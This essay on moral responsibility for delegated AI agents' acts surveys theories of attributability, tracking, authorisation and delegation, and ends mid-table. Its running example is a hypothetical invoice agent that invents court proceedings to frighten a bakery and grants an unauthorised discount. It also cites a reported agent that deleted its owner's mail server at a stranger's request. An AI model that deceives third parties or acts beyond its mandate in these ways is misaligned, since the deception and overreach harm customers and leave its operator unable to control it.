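# Which actions of a delegated AI agent are attributable to its operator

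## What does it mean to say that an agent's act is someone's responsibility?

An AI agent is a computer system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task for someone by choosing and taking steps itself. It can send messages, spend money and change files, and it may take hundreds of steps before anyone looks. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe a change from systems that answer to systems that act. If a chatbot gives bad advice, a person still decides whether to follow it, but when an agent does something harmful, the act has already happened, and the person it acted for may first hear of it from whoever was hurt.

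Who is responsible for an AI agent's acts is a question in moral philosophy, law and AI governance. People have long argued about who is at fault when work they hand to servants, employees or solicitors goes wrong. An employee who bullies a customer can bear some of the blame, but on the prevailing view an AI agent cannot, so either some person or organisation is responsible for what it does, or nobody is.

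### Forty overdue invoices

Suppose a small firm that repairs restaurant kitchens has forty overdue invoices. The owner gives an AI agent access to the firm's email and accounts, and her only instruction is to send reminders and get the invoices paid this month. The agent sends the reminders. It also offers a café a 5% discount for paying by Friday, though the owner had not mentioned discounts. And it tells a bakery that the firm has begun court proceedings and that the bakery will have to bear the costs. There are no proceedings, and it never occurred to the owner that the agent might invent some. The bakery pays a lawyer to find out that the claim is false.

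The firm here is the operator, the person or organisation that sets the agent to work and for whom it acts. The owner typed the line, but the difference between her and the firm matters little in a business this size. It might matter a good deal in a company of thousands, where one department buys the agent and a clerk in another gives it the task. The developer is the organisation that trained the model or built the agent, and so shaped how it tends to behave, without knowing anything about the bakery. Lawyers and economists also speak of a principal, which is anyone who delegates a task to another who acts for them. The firm is a principal here, as it would be if it had hired a human debt collector.

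People tend to hold an AI agent's owner responsible for what the agent does, but this needs justification when the owner neither knew of the act nor agreed to it. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies of AI agents at work, the people around the agents often assumed, without saying so, that the owner was responsible. Yet in one case, an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge or consent.

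Identifying an agent's operator also does little to settle whose act it was. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) treats "agent attribution" as the technical problem of linking an agent seen doing harm to the operator behind it. It proposes planting a marker, or canary, that lets the model's vendor recover the session and the account. This is useful when nobody knows where an agent came from. The bakery already knows whose agent sent the threat, because the email came from the firm's own address, but it can still wonder whose act the threat was.

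### Four meanings of one word

Part of the difficulty is the word "responsible". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have no settled way of dividing responsibility into types. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart offered a useful division into four, which *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts to AI.

Causal responsibility is the most general of the four. Someone is causally responsible for an outcome if they are a cause of it, even if they are not the only cause or the main one. Porter and colleagues suggest counting something as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. By that test, the owner's instruction, the developer's training of the model, and the bakery's unpaid bill all helped to cause the threat.

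When people speak of having responsibilities, they mean role-responsibility, the tasks and moral or legal duties that come with a position. The owner of a firm, for example, has a duty not to deceive its customers, regardless of who or what writes to them.

Someone is legally responsible for an act if they can be punished or made to pay compensation for it. Courts and legislatures set their own rules for this, and under those rules someone can be legally responsible without being morally responsible. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) gives the examples of strict liability, which requires no fault, and vicarious liability, under which an employer typically pays for an employee's wrongs.

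Moral responsibility concerns whether an act is someone's own, whether they owe others an account of it, and whether blame would be fair. This is the sense in which it is hardest to say whose act the threat is.

The four depend on one another. In Porter and colleagues' scheme, nobody is morally responsible for something they did not help to cause, and nobody deserves blame unless they have fallen short of some moral duty or standard. But causing a harm is never enough by itself to make someone blameworthy. People often lose sight of this. Porter and colleagues report that NHS England advises those who investigate patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because people hear an accusation in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. That person caused the explosion,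 but it may still be wrong to blame them.

Porter and colleagues hold the agent responsible only in the senses that it caused the threat and had a task. No legal system recognises AI systems as legal persons, and Porter and colleagues argue that they are not moral agents either, because they cannot choose to act otherwise than they do. That reason is debatable, since today's models decline some requests, and a refusal looks from the outside a lot like a choice. Other philosophers also deny that AI systems are moral agents, but cite a lack of consciousness, of understanding, or of reasons of their own. Porter and colleagues write "action" with an asterisk when a machine is the actor, to distinguish it from a person's action. If they are right, an inquiry into the threat can start with the agent but must also look beyond it.

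### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility, control and knowledge, which go back to Aristotle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) links the control condition to whether the person was acting freely, and the knowledge condition to whether she was aware of what she was doing.

The same entry describes a case in which John presses a button that he takes for a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. John acted freely, so he cannot claim that he lacked control, but he did not know what he was doing. To be blameworthy, it seems, he would have to be aware that he was starting a treadmill with someone on it, of what makes that wrong, and of what was likely to follow. Some philosophers add that he must have believed he had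 an alternative. Ignorance is not always an excuse, however. If there was a conspicuous warning sign above the button and John had not bothered to read it, most people would blame him for his ignorance.

Philosophers disagree about how precisely a person must foresee a harm to be responsible for it. Some require a belief that an event of just this kind might happen, while others require only a belief that somebody might get hurt. The two standards give much the same result for a button on a wall, but they can give opposite results for the operator of an AI agent. The kitchen firm's owner may well have thought, vaguely, that an agent with access to her email could upset a customer, while nothing like a bogus lawsuit had crossed her mind. Many philosophers ask what a person could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not she did. The answer then depends on what a sensible owner ought to know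 about AI agents, which changes from year to year.

Whether the owner controlled the act is no easier to settle. A person can cause something without controlling it. *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* (Levy 2005) gives the example of blades of grass, which we bend as we walk but do not control. The owner controlled whether the agent ran, which accounts it could reach and when to switch it off. She did not control the sentence about court proceedings as she would have if she had typed it. It is hard to say whether her control over running the agent extends to that sentence.

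A person who fails one of these conditions has an excuse, which is different from an exemption. Someone who injures you by accident and says so is asking you to excuse that one act, and you can still expect better of them. A very young child is exempt because nobody can reasonably demand better behaviour of them. If the prevailing view of AI is correct, the agent is exempt and the operator has at most an excuse, so the operator's responsibility depends largely on how good that excuse is.

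### Character, judgment and regard

There may be more than one kind of moral responsibility, an idea that grew out of a disagreement between Susan Wolf and Gary Watson. On some theories, including an early one of Watson's, a person is responsible for any conduct that comes from her own values. Wolf objected that this is shallow. Someone whose values were formed by a brutal childhood may act on them wholeheartedly, and saying that the bad act came from a bad self does not show that the person deserves blame for it.

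Watson replied in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996) that tracing an act to what a person stands for is not shallow, because it tells us something important about her and may justify thinking better or worse of her. This is responsibility as attributability. We also make demands on one another and act against those who flout them, which is accountability. Wolf had a point about accountability, since sanctions have to be fair in a way that opinions do not. As Levy explains, accountability therefore requires that the person had a reasonable opportunity to avoid breaking the standard, while attributability requires fairly little control. That opportunity can come well before the harm. Someone who takes a post as a doctor, knowing what skills it requires, cannot excuse the harm she does by saying that she lacked them, because she could have turned the post down.

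The remaining sense comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Many of our attitudes depend on our judgments about reasons, so other people can sensibly ask us to justify them. We can ask a man to defend his politics, but it would be absurd to ask him to defend his height. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, called this sense answerability and argued that Scanlon's theory conflated it with attributability and neglected accountability. He holds that a full theory needs all three, though Smith (2012), in a reply with the same main title, maintains that answerability is the only kind of responsibility.

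In a later book, *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015), Shoemaker tied each sense to something people care about in one another and to a pair of feelings they have in response to it. Talbert (2016) explains the scheme clearly in a review of the book.

Attributability concerns character, which for Shoemaker means what a person cares about and is committed to. It warrants admiration or disdain. A psychopath is responsible only in this sense. He can be cruel, and we may despise the cruelty. But he has serious trouble seeing other people's interests as reasons, so criticising him for weighing those reasons badly is misplaced, and he cannot take in what we try to convey when we blame him angrily.

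Answerability concerns a person's judgment. Someone is answerable for an act when others can properly ask for her reasons for doing it instead of something else, which presupposes that she could see the case for the alternative. She may feel pride or regret about the act, and others may approve or disapprove. In one of Shoemaker's examples, which Smith retells, Martha drops hints every year about the anniversary present she would like, and every year her husband George misses them and gives her carnations, her least favourite flower. She is disappointed in him but does not resent him or want to punish him. In another version, she discovers that he has been having affairs and swings a golf club at him. George is answerable for the carnations but not accountable for them. A poor judgment also need not reveal anything about a person's character, since people do act on whims.

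Baum and colleagues use the same distinction between owing reasons and deserving blame when they write about AI agents. On their account, others can demand reasons from a person who must answer for a harmful series of actions, but this alone does not make her a fitting target of resentment.

Accountability concerns regard, meaning whether a person takes other people and their point of view seriously. It makes anger and gratitude appropriate. If someone is accountable for an act, others can fairly blame or sanction them, or make them put it right. A cutting remark made on a whim can show real disregard for its target without revealing anything lasting about the speaker. Shoemaker also suggests that it may be wrong to criticise an adult with a mild intellectual disability for poor moral judgment, though he may still be able to meet the demand that he feel what he has done to someone. Shoemaker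 thinks this demand is part of anger. Talbert doubts this because people stay angry with the dead, who will never acknowledge anything.

Writers on AI do not always keep to these meanings. Porter and colleagues borrow Watson's two terms, but they define attributability as authorship of an outcome and require both control and knowledge for it. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen an act, it is attributable to nobody, and because they make attributability a condition of accountability, nobody can be blamed for it either. In Watson's sense, an act is attributable to a person if it expresses what that person values. If the kitchen firm has always cared a great deal about getting its money and very little about how, the act might be attributable to it in Watson's sense but not in Porter and colleagues'. Both senses fit a looser definition, on which an act is attributable to someone when it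 is theirs in a way that makes it a basis for judging them.

Another difficulty is that Shoemaker's cases are all about individual human beings, whereas many operators are organisations, which do not feel regret. Porter and colleagues count institutions as moral agents, but in a weak sense, in which an institution's agency reduces to that of its members. This is easy to accept for a business with one owner, since the firm's character is close to hers. It is harder for a bank, where one would probably have to look at what the bank rewards and tolerates.

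### The threat to the bakery

Is the false threat attributable to the firm? It went out in the firm's name and served the firm's purpose. But the owner would have been appalled to read it, and the wording may reflect how the developer trained the model more than anything the firm stands for.

Is the firm answerable for the threat? The bakery will certainly ask why. The firm's owner has no reason to give for making the threat, because she never had one. She has reasons for using an agent, and perhaps for telling it so little, but it is not obvious that these answer the bakery's question.

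The bakery and the firm's owner may disagree about whether the firm is accountable. The bakery is angry and wants an apology and repayment of its lawyer's fee. It may feel that a firm that lets a machine deal with its customers unsupervised has already shown them too little regard. The firm's owner may feel that she had no fair chance to prevent something she had never imagined.

The same questions apply to the developer, which knew far more than the owner about how the model behaves but nothing about the bakery. The answers can also differ. Somebody could hold that the firm owes the bakery an explanation and the fee without thinking any worse of the owner. The café's discount raises the questions in a milder form, and the owner might even be glad to call that act her own.

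### How much the owner left to the agent

So far the owner has typed one line and gone back to her kitchens. She could have set the agent to work differently, and that may change the answers. In blanket deference, the operator lets the agent's decisions stand without checking individual actions. In partial review, the operator checks or approves some actions and lets the rest through. In spec-writing, the operator sets the agent's goal and limits in advance and leaves the steps to it.

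An operator who reviews everything an agent does has hardly delegated. Baum and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. It sorts her messages, drafts replies and declines meetings, dealing with dozens of items an hour. If she approves each item separately, she loses the time the agent was meant to save. If she looks only at the overall pattern, she may find out too late that the agent has been turning away her own students, each time for a reasonable reason such as a scheduling conflict. Baum and colleagues suggest that she put her effort into the instructions, specify in them when the agent must come back to her, and revise them once she has seen what it did.

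In practice an operator can mix all of these. The kitchen firm's owner might write a rule about discounts, read every tenth email before it goes out and let the agent send the rest unread, and the threat to the bakery could easily be in one of those.

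## On what grounds can an AI agent's act be its operator's own?

Calling an act attributable to someone can mean that it shows what she is like, as telling a cruel joke does. It can also mean that the act is hers as a principal, because somebody else did it for her and in her name.

An act can belong to someone without revealing anything about her. In *Proxy Assertion*, Ludwig gives the example of a homeowner who is out of the country and grants someone power of attorney to complete the sale of her house. When the stand-in signs the papers, the homeowner has sold the house, but we learn almost nothing about her character.

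Conversely, suppose a bank pays its clerks by the number of accounts they open, but its handbook forbids them to open any without the customer's consent. A clerk who opens one without consent disobeys the bank, which can deny that he was acting for it. But his act may still reveal a lot about what the bank cares about.

So an AI agent's act can reflect its operator's values without the operator having to answer for it as its principal, and having to answer for it is no reason to think badly of her. It is easy to infer one from the other. The owner of the bakery that received the false threat of court proceedings might well judge the kitchen firm's character by the email because it came from the firm's address.

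Philosophers have proposed at least four grounds on which an agent's act might be its operator's own. Expression supports the idea that the act shows what the operator is like, while authorisation and delegation support the idea that it belongs to her as principal. Tracking, which concerns whether a machine responds to people's reasons, falls somewhere between these two ideas.

### Expression

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. One addict may hate his craving for a drug, while another with an equally strong craving is glad to have it. Frankfurt thought that when the willing addict takes the drug, the act is his own in a way that the unwilling addict's is not. Wolf called theories of this kind, including Watson's early theory about a person's own values, "deep self" views. In a more recent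 version, Chandra Sripada holds that an act expresses a person's deep self when the things she cares about move her to do it.

These theories are about a single mind, so applying them to an operator means treating the AI agent as another way she expresses her values. The reminders clearly express what the kitchen firm's owner wanted, since she wanted her money and asked for them, but they reveal little about her because nearly every firm wants its bills paid. The café's 5% discount might express a preference for quick cash and goodwill over the full price, if she has that preference, but the threat goes against her values.

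Chai and Railton (2025) note in *Agency in Humans and AI* that, for now, people mostly set the goals of AI agents, while the agents work out the sub-goals and plans. This makes it hard to judge an operator's character from her agent's behaviour, because people's scruples show mainly in the means they are willing to use. The owner wanted to get paid, but the agent invented the lawsuit as a means to that goal.

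Even if the owner is a bully who would have loved the email to the bakery, the threat in it doesn't express her values. A kind owner who typed the same line would have got the same email, so the bully's values made no difference to what the agent wrote, and the email matches them only by luck.

A defender of the expression view can reply that an operator's values may affect her agent through more than the wording of one instruction. She may have given the agent ten years of her own nasty emails to learn the firm's tone from, or kept it running after it first frightened a customer. It seems right that her values made a difference in those cases, but the argument now rests on what the operator herself did, and the agent's email has become evidence about that. There is hardly any such evidence in the case as described, where she gave one bland line of instruction.

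### Tracking

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners and many governments agreed that people should keep meaningful control over such weapons, but nobody had a detailed theory of what this meant. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes the aim as a kind of control that always leaves someone morally responsible for what the system does.

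*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes a theory of such control based on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of ordinary responsibility. On that account, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it was her own and was at least moderately responsive to reasons. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see an injured person in the street and recognise that he ought to help, but be unable to go out, so his reasons don't affect what he does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and ask whether the machine's behaviour responds to those people's reasons.

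They borrow a test for this from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which depends on what would have happened if things had been different. Suppose a commander uses a system to find out whether there are children near a target. The system tracks that fact only if both of these hold:

- If children were there, the system would register them.
- If no children were there, the system would not register any.

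A correct result is not enough to make an agent's act its operator's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error but was later found to rely on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

A machine under meaningful human control has to track moral reasons as well as facts. If the people whose reasons matter had good reason to call off an attack, the machine's behaviour would have to change accordingly. A tracing condition also requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the machine be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but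 overestimate the weapon. No one understands both things, so the weapon is not under meaningful human control, even if both groups mean well.

The reminders probably pass the tracking test, since the agent would presumably not have written to a customer whose payment already showed in the accounts. Whether the discount passes depends on what the agent would have done if the owner had had a reason to refuse one. If it would still have offered 5% off when the accounts showed a profit of only 3% on the café's job, it was following a habit of business correspondence and not the owner's reasons.

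The threat fails Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition, which requires responsiveness to the moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The agent responded to the owner's wish for the money, but it announced court proceedings even though there were none and she had reasons not to lie to a customer. The two authors compare machines that lack this responsiveness to people acting under the influence of powerful drugs, whose minds cause what they do without rationally controlling it.

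Even the reminders might not meet the tracing condition, since the owner may know little about what her agent can do. The developer knows much more, but may think what the agent tells customers is the owner's concern.

Tracking is not enough to make an act the operator's own, however, because the reasons a machine tracks need not be the operator's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that they may belong to designers, lawmakers or other people along the chain. A driverless car ought to follow the traffic laws and ignore its passenger's private interpretation of them. If it does, it may be under human control, but this doesn't make its driving the passenger's own.

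One could reply that an invoice agent, unlike a car on a public road, works for one firm and so should respond mainly to that firm's reasons. That is plausible, but it adds to the theory, because we need to know whom the agent is acting for before we can say whose reasons it ought to track.

Tracking also seems to reward people for choosing bad agents, since the more erratic the agent, the less of what it does would be its operator's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that users have a prior obligation to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. They describe a pilot locked into a flight system that prevents him from avoiding a collision. If he could have checked the system beforehand and didn't, he may be responsible for the crash. If he checked properly and the designers had let him down, responsibility may trace back to them. This deals with the careless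 operator, but it relies on her earlier choice rather than on whether the agent tracked her reasons.

### Authorisation

In chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes distinguished the actor, who speaks or acts on another's behalf, from the author, who authorized the actor and therefore owns what the actor says and does. The author owns an act even if he did not know about it or it was out of character for him. But if he limited the actor's authority, he owns only what falls within those limits.

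Ludwig's account of proxy agency is a modern relative of this idea. In proxy agency, one agent's act, in the right circumstances, makes it the case that another agent has done something. His main example is the spokesperson. In March 2017, Kevin Lewis said on Barack Obama's behalf that neither Obama nor any White House official under him had ordered surveillance of any US citizen. Lewis spoke the words, but Obama was committed to their truth. A spokesperson may even privately believe the statement is false, and if the principal knows it is false, the principal is the one lying. The principal can be asleep or dead when the spokesperson speaks.

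This works because people accept certain arrangements. The principal has to appoint the spokesperson, and the audience has to understand how spokespeople work and know that this person is one. Ludwig compares it to chess, where a piece of wood can serve as a rook only because the players treat it as one.

The owner told her agent to send reminders, so the reminders seem to be hers. Whether she authorised the discount depends on whether "get the invoices paid this month" implicitly permitted it. One human bookkeeper might take the instruction to cover a small discount, and another would ask first. Courts have long dealt with such disputes about the scope of authority.

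Ludwig says that when a spokesperson has to answer questions in her own words, we can't credit the principal with intending those specific words. *Proxy Responsibility* (Garcia-Godinez, 2026) makes a similar point about descriptions. Suppose a company authorises its spokesperson to announce a new policy without specifying the wording, and she uses insulting words. The company announced the policy, but it may be wrong to say that the company delivered the insults. Similarly, although there was only one email, it may be true that the kitchen firm asked the bakery for payment but false that the firm told the bakery about a lawsuit.

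Garcia-Godinez also holds that a principal can pass on only powers that she has. He concludes that someone who orders a killing does not kill "by proxy", because nobody can authorise a killing. The owner had no right to deceive the bakery about a lawsuit, so on this view she could not have authorised the threat.

Garcia-Godinez distinguishes authorship of an act from ownership of its consequences, so a principal, such as a dishonest operator, does not always escape the consequences of an act she didn't author. An employer may have to pay for an employee's negligence even though the negligent conduct was entirely the employee's. A company may also be liable for failing to supervise a spokesperson who said things she had no authority to say.

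#### Can software accept a mandate?

The argument so far assumes that an AI agent can be a proxy, which Garcia-Godinez would probably deny. On his account, a proxy has to be an autonomous agent who acts for its own reasons, and it has to accept the role rather than have it imposed. A dog cannot be its owner's proxy, even if the owner has to pay for the damage it does. If software cannot accept a mandate either, then even the reminders do not count as the firm's own acts on this ground.

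Other philosophers have raised the same doubt about statements in particular. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that asserting something is an action that requires moral agency, so what a machine "asserts" can justify a belief only if some person accepts responsibility for it. They also warn against holding people responsible for claims they never asserted. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* points out that statements and promises create commitments to particular people, and argues that treating chatbots as proxies can't settle who is bound by those commitments. The bakery wanted to know who, if anyone, took responsibility for the claim that it was being sued.

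Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, gives the most developed reply. She thinks we delegate whenever we hand over a task that requires decisions and leave those decisions to whoever or whatever takes it on, though she accepts that human delegates consent to their mandates and today's machines do not. A washing machine isn't a delegate, because its makers and its user have settled in advance what it will do. An autonomous system's instructions leave much of this open, and the system settles the rest itself, perhaps entirely mindlessly.

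Porter's reply shows that a handover takes place, but not that it gives the software standing to speak for the firm, which is what the objection denied. Ludwig's theory suggests a better answer. He distinguishes the role of a judge or a spokesperson, which someone fills by exercising her own agency, from the function of a banknote, which needs only the acceptance of the people who use it. People could treat messages from a firm's address as binding on the firm, much as they treat printed paper as money, without the software having to accept anything.

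This lets the reminders, and perhaps the discount, count as the firm's own acts, but it creates a problem when the agent exceeds its authority, which a banknote cannot do. When a human proxy exceeds her authority, Garcia-Godinez makes her the author of the act and says that she must make good the damage. If the AI agent does so and the firm disowns the result, the bakery has no proxy from whom to seek compensation, which is one way a responsibility gap might arise.

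The bakery may also not have known that software wrote the email, whereas Ludwig's account requires the audience to know that it is dealing with a spokesperson. If the email carried the owner's signature, she let the bakery take it for her own words, which would make it harder for her to complain that the agent had no authority to say what it said.

### Delegation

Delegation is a different ground because it does not require the act to fall within what the operator permitted. On this view, the operator is responsible because she chose to hand over the task. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, whose work Porter builds on, distinguishes using appliances to cook from having someone cook for you. People delegate to save time or get better results, and they give up control over how the task is done. But Di Nucci denies that they can also hand over their moral responsibility, because he thinks responsibility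 cannot be transferred.

Zoë Porter develops this into an argument about harms that nobody foresaw. She starts with a drunk driver who hits a child. By then he may have little control over the car and little awareness of what he is doing, but neither excuses him, because he chose to drink and to drive. Someone who delegates to an AI system likewise makes a choice that later leaves them without control or knowledge. A manager who asks an assistant to arrange a meeting doesn't control the choice of room, because the assistant makes it.

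Porter argues that the consequences of what a delegated system does are as attributable to its principals as if they had acted personally, whether or not they foresaw them. She calls this the principal-proxy tracing principle and bases it on two features of delegation. The system takes the place of a person in carrying out the task, and it does so with the principal's authorisation and in the principal's name. She thinks these features make the relation asymmetric, with the responsibility on the principal's side. Porter recognises that having started something is not enough without them. If you organise a cricket match and the ball knocks out a fielder, you aren't responsible for the injury merely because there would have been no match without you.

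Porter speaks of principals in the plural because the decision to delegate is made at several levels. In one of her examples, a self-driving car carrying a woman called Jacinta hits a child. Jacinta is a principal because she handed over the driving. The regulators who approved such cars and the engineers who shaped how this one behaves are principals too. The car takes Jacinta's place on the road, but the way it drives represents the engineers' decisions. To keep the number of principals manageable, Porter counts only the people who make the final decision at each level. On this view, all three invoice acts, including the threat, are attributable both to the kitchen firm's owner and to the people at the developer who judged the agent ready for use.

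#### Porter's separate test for blame

Porter does not infer from this that the owner deserves blame, because she follows T. M. Scanlon in treating attributability as only a precondition of blame. If a harm is attributable to someone, that person is open to moral appraisal and others can demand a justification. (Shoemaker would call part of this answerability.) Whether the person is blameworthy depends on how good the justification is, and in particular on how he or she treated the people exposed to the risk.

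To escape blame, a principal has to meet three requirements:

1. She was not negligent.
2. The assessment of the risk took in moral considerations as well as the likelihood and severity of harm, such as whether the people exposed to the risk benefit from it and whether they can refuse it.
3. The purpose of delegating was good enough to justify exposing them to the risk.

The last requirement is very strict. Even if Jacinta was careful, she is partly to blame for the child's injury if she took the car because it was a new toy, but she might not be if she took it to reduce pollution. A firm that wants its invoices paid has an ordinary commercial purpose, and Porter says that imposing risks on others for one's own profit shows too little regard for them. So it seems that even a perfectly careful owner could be to blame for the threat.

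Porter calls the test a rule of thumb and leaves room for judgment in particular cases. She defends its strictness by citing serious risks, such as a missile strike that contaminates a village's drinking water or a lifting robot that injures an elderly man. It is much less clear that the same standard should apply to the risk of an offensive email. To the worry that nobody could then impose even a small risk without a moral justification, she replies that many copies of a system may cause the same unlikely harm, so a great many people are exposed to it. That does apply to invoice agents, since thousands of firms might be running the same one. But it seems to be a stronger reason to expect care from the developer than to blame one small firm that was careful.

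#### Does tracing prove too much?

In the usual drunk-driver example, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tell it, the driver chooses to drink knowing that she will drive and may cause a serious accident. Porter's principle does not require the operator to know that harm may result. Suppose that the agent, while chasing the café's invoice, had sent the health inspectors a false report of rats in the café's kitchen. Under Porter's principle, this too would be attributable to the owner as if she had done it herself.

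If a human debt collector made up a lawsuit on his own initiative, most of us would blame him first, and the firm only if it had hired him carelessly or encouraged such lies. Porter agrees that a human proxy who deliberately exceeds his mandate is responsible for what he does, but she thinks the principal shares that responsibility. Garcia-Godinez disagrees, arguing that an act outside the proxy's powers is the proxy's own. Replacing the collector with software removes someone who could share the responsibility, but it doesn't obviously make the lie any more the firm's.

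Porter replies that attributability requires less of people than it seems to. They only have to answer for a morally significant decision, and some may have more to answer for than others, depending on their part in it. She also thinks a less demanding principle would encourage "agency laundering", in which people use a technology to avoid accounting for bad outcomes.

The reply makes the principle easier to accept by weakening it. Almost everyone would agree that the owner should have to explain why she let an agent contact forty customers with one line of instruction. The claim that the threat is hers as if she had typed it is much stronger, and her duty to explain the delegation does not establish it. Porter connects the two by arguing that the agent was authorised to act in the owner's name. That works for the reminders, but it assumes what is in dispute about the threat, since the owner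 never authorised anything like it.

In her later work Porter seems to have taken a more cautious position, since Porter and colleagues make control and knowledge conditions of attributability.

### The three acts compared

The table applies each ground to the kitchen firm, assuming that an AI agent can have the standing of a proxy. If it can't, every answer in the authorisation row becomes "no".

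| Ground | Reminders | Café's discount | Threat to the bakery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression | Yes, but they reveal little | Only if the owner's own priorities led to it | No |
| Tracking | Probably | Only if the agent would have held back when she had reason to refuse | No |
| Authorisation | Yes | Only if her instruction implied it | No, though asking for payment was authorised |
| Delegation | Yes | Yes | Yes, with blame a separate matter |

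All four grounds support calling the reminders the firm's own, though tracking supports this less firmly. For the discount, three of the grounds each depend on a different fact that the story leaves out. If a generous owner had forbidden all discounts in writing, but her agent had learned to give them from her old emails and offered one anyway, the discount would express her values without her authority. Another owner might hate discounts and authorise them only because her accountant insists.

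The grounds conflict most over the threat, and changing the facts can change the result on one ground but not on the others. If the owner had spent years praising her staff for scaring debtors, and had given the agent their emails to imitate, the threat would express what the firm values. On Garcia-Godinez's view it would still be unauthorised, because the owner had no right to make it. If she had instead begun legal proceedings, reluctantly and on her solicitor's advice, and had told the agent to mention them, the announcement would be true, authorised and hers as principal, but poor evidence of her character.

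The answers in the last column don't determine who should pay the bakery's lawyer. Garcia-Godinez would deny that the firm authored the threat, but still allows that a principal may owe compensation for supervising its proxy badly. Porter would attribute the threat to the owner, but would want to hear the owner's justification before blaming her.

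## If nobody chose or foresaw the act, must anyone answer for it?

Nobody chose or foresaw the false threat to the bakery, and on the prevailing view the AI agent that wrote it cannot be responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning that it seems someone should be responsible for a harm, but nobody meets the usual conditions.

### The argument for a gap

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) begins with an ordinary rule about machines. A manufacturer tells people what a machine will do, often in a manual, and whoever then uses it as intended takes over both control and responsibility. For example, you are responsible if you burn your house down with a candle, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects that to happen.

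The rule stops working when a machine changes its own behaviour in use. Matthias imagines a lift system that learns an office tower's traffic by trial and error. It leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, since the system had adjusted its own settings after installation. The mistake isn't a defect either, because a system that learns this way has to make some mistakes.

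Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a human pilot had done this, we would charge him with a war crime. Sparrow considers three candidates for the charge and rejects them all:

- The programmers may have warned the army about the system's limits. And the more it learns from experience, the less they can predict or control it, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
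- The commanding officer is responsible when an artillery shell lands off target. But this weapon picks its own targets, and his orders do not determine which ones.
- The machine could be responsible only if we could punish it, which would require it to suffer in a way that moved us as human suffering does.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make too many of their own decisions for their commanders to control them but do not understand enough to be responsible themselves.

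Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. People are responsible for an act only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about it.
2. For some of the things that autonomous machines do, no human being had enough of either.
3. The machines are not responsible for those things.
4. Somebody ought to be.

The first three imply that nobody is responsible, and the last makes that a problem. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), points out that nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets either, and we don't call that a gap. Sparrow thinks somebody ought to be responsible because killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin. He adds that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and what that person's reasons were. He concludes that armies should not use such weapons. Matthias thinks society can't do without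 learning machines, so morality and the law will have to find a way to deal with the gap.

### Does the owner really lack control?

Matthias accepts that sometimes nobody is responsible for a loss. If a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole, we call it bad luck and share the cost. The false threat could be called bad luck too, but it is harder to tell the bakery to put up with it. The people who sent the vehicle to Mars wanted it there, whereas the bakery had no say in the firm's use of an agent and still had to pay a lawyer.

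The premise about control seems weaker for an invoice agent than for a weapon. Matthias and Sparrow both explain why a human can't approve each decision. A machine that diagnoses lung cancer is meant for places with no expert to check it, and air combat may soon be too fast for people. But the kitchen firm's owner could have read forty emails. She lacked control over them because she chose to do something else, and tracing theories hold that such a choice can make her responsible for what happens later. The argument is stronger for an operator whose agent sends forty thousand emails or writes in a language she can't read.

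In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies to Sparrow that the military can settle who is responsible within its chain of command. This is plausible for an army, which gives everyone a rank and duties before anything goes wrong. A small firm and the developer of its AI agent have no common superior, though someone could assign them duties in advance.

### Four gaps instead of one

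In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) think that Matthias put too much weight on learning. A machine that learns nothing while in use can still surprise people if its workings are opaque or if it is one part of a complicated system. Long before AI, large bureaucracies had a similar difficulty, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a bad outcome that each has a decent excuse.

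They also argue that people have used "responsibility gap" for at least four different problems. The table lists their four types, with an example from the invoice case where there is one.

| Gap | What goes missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame, because of what they intended, knew or controlled | Nobody could have predicted the threat, so everybody has an excuse |
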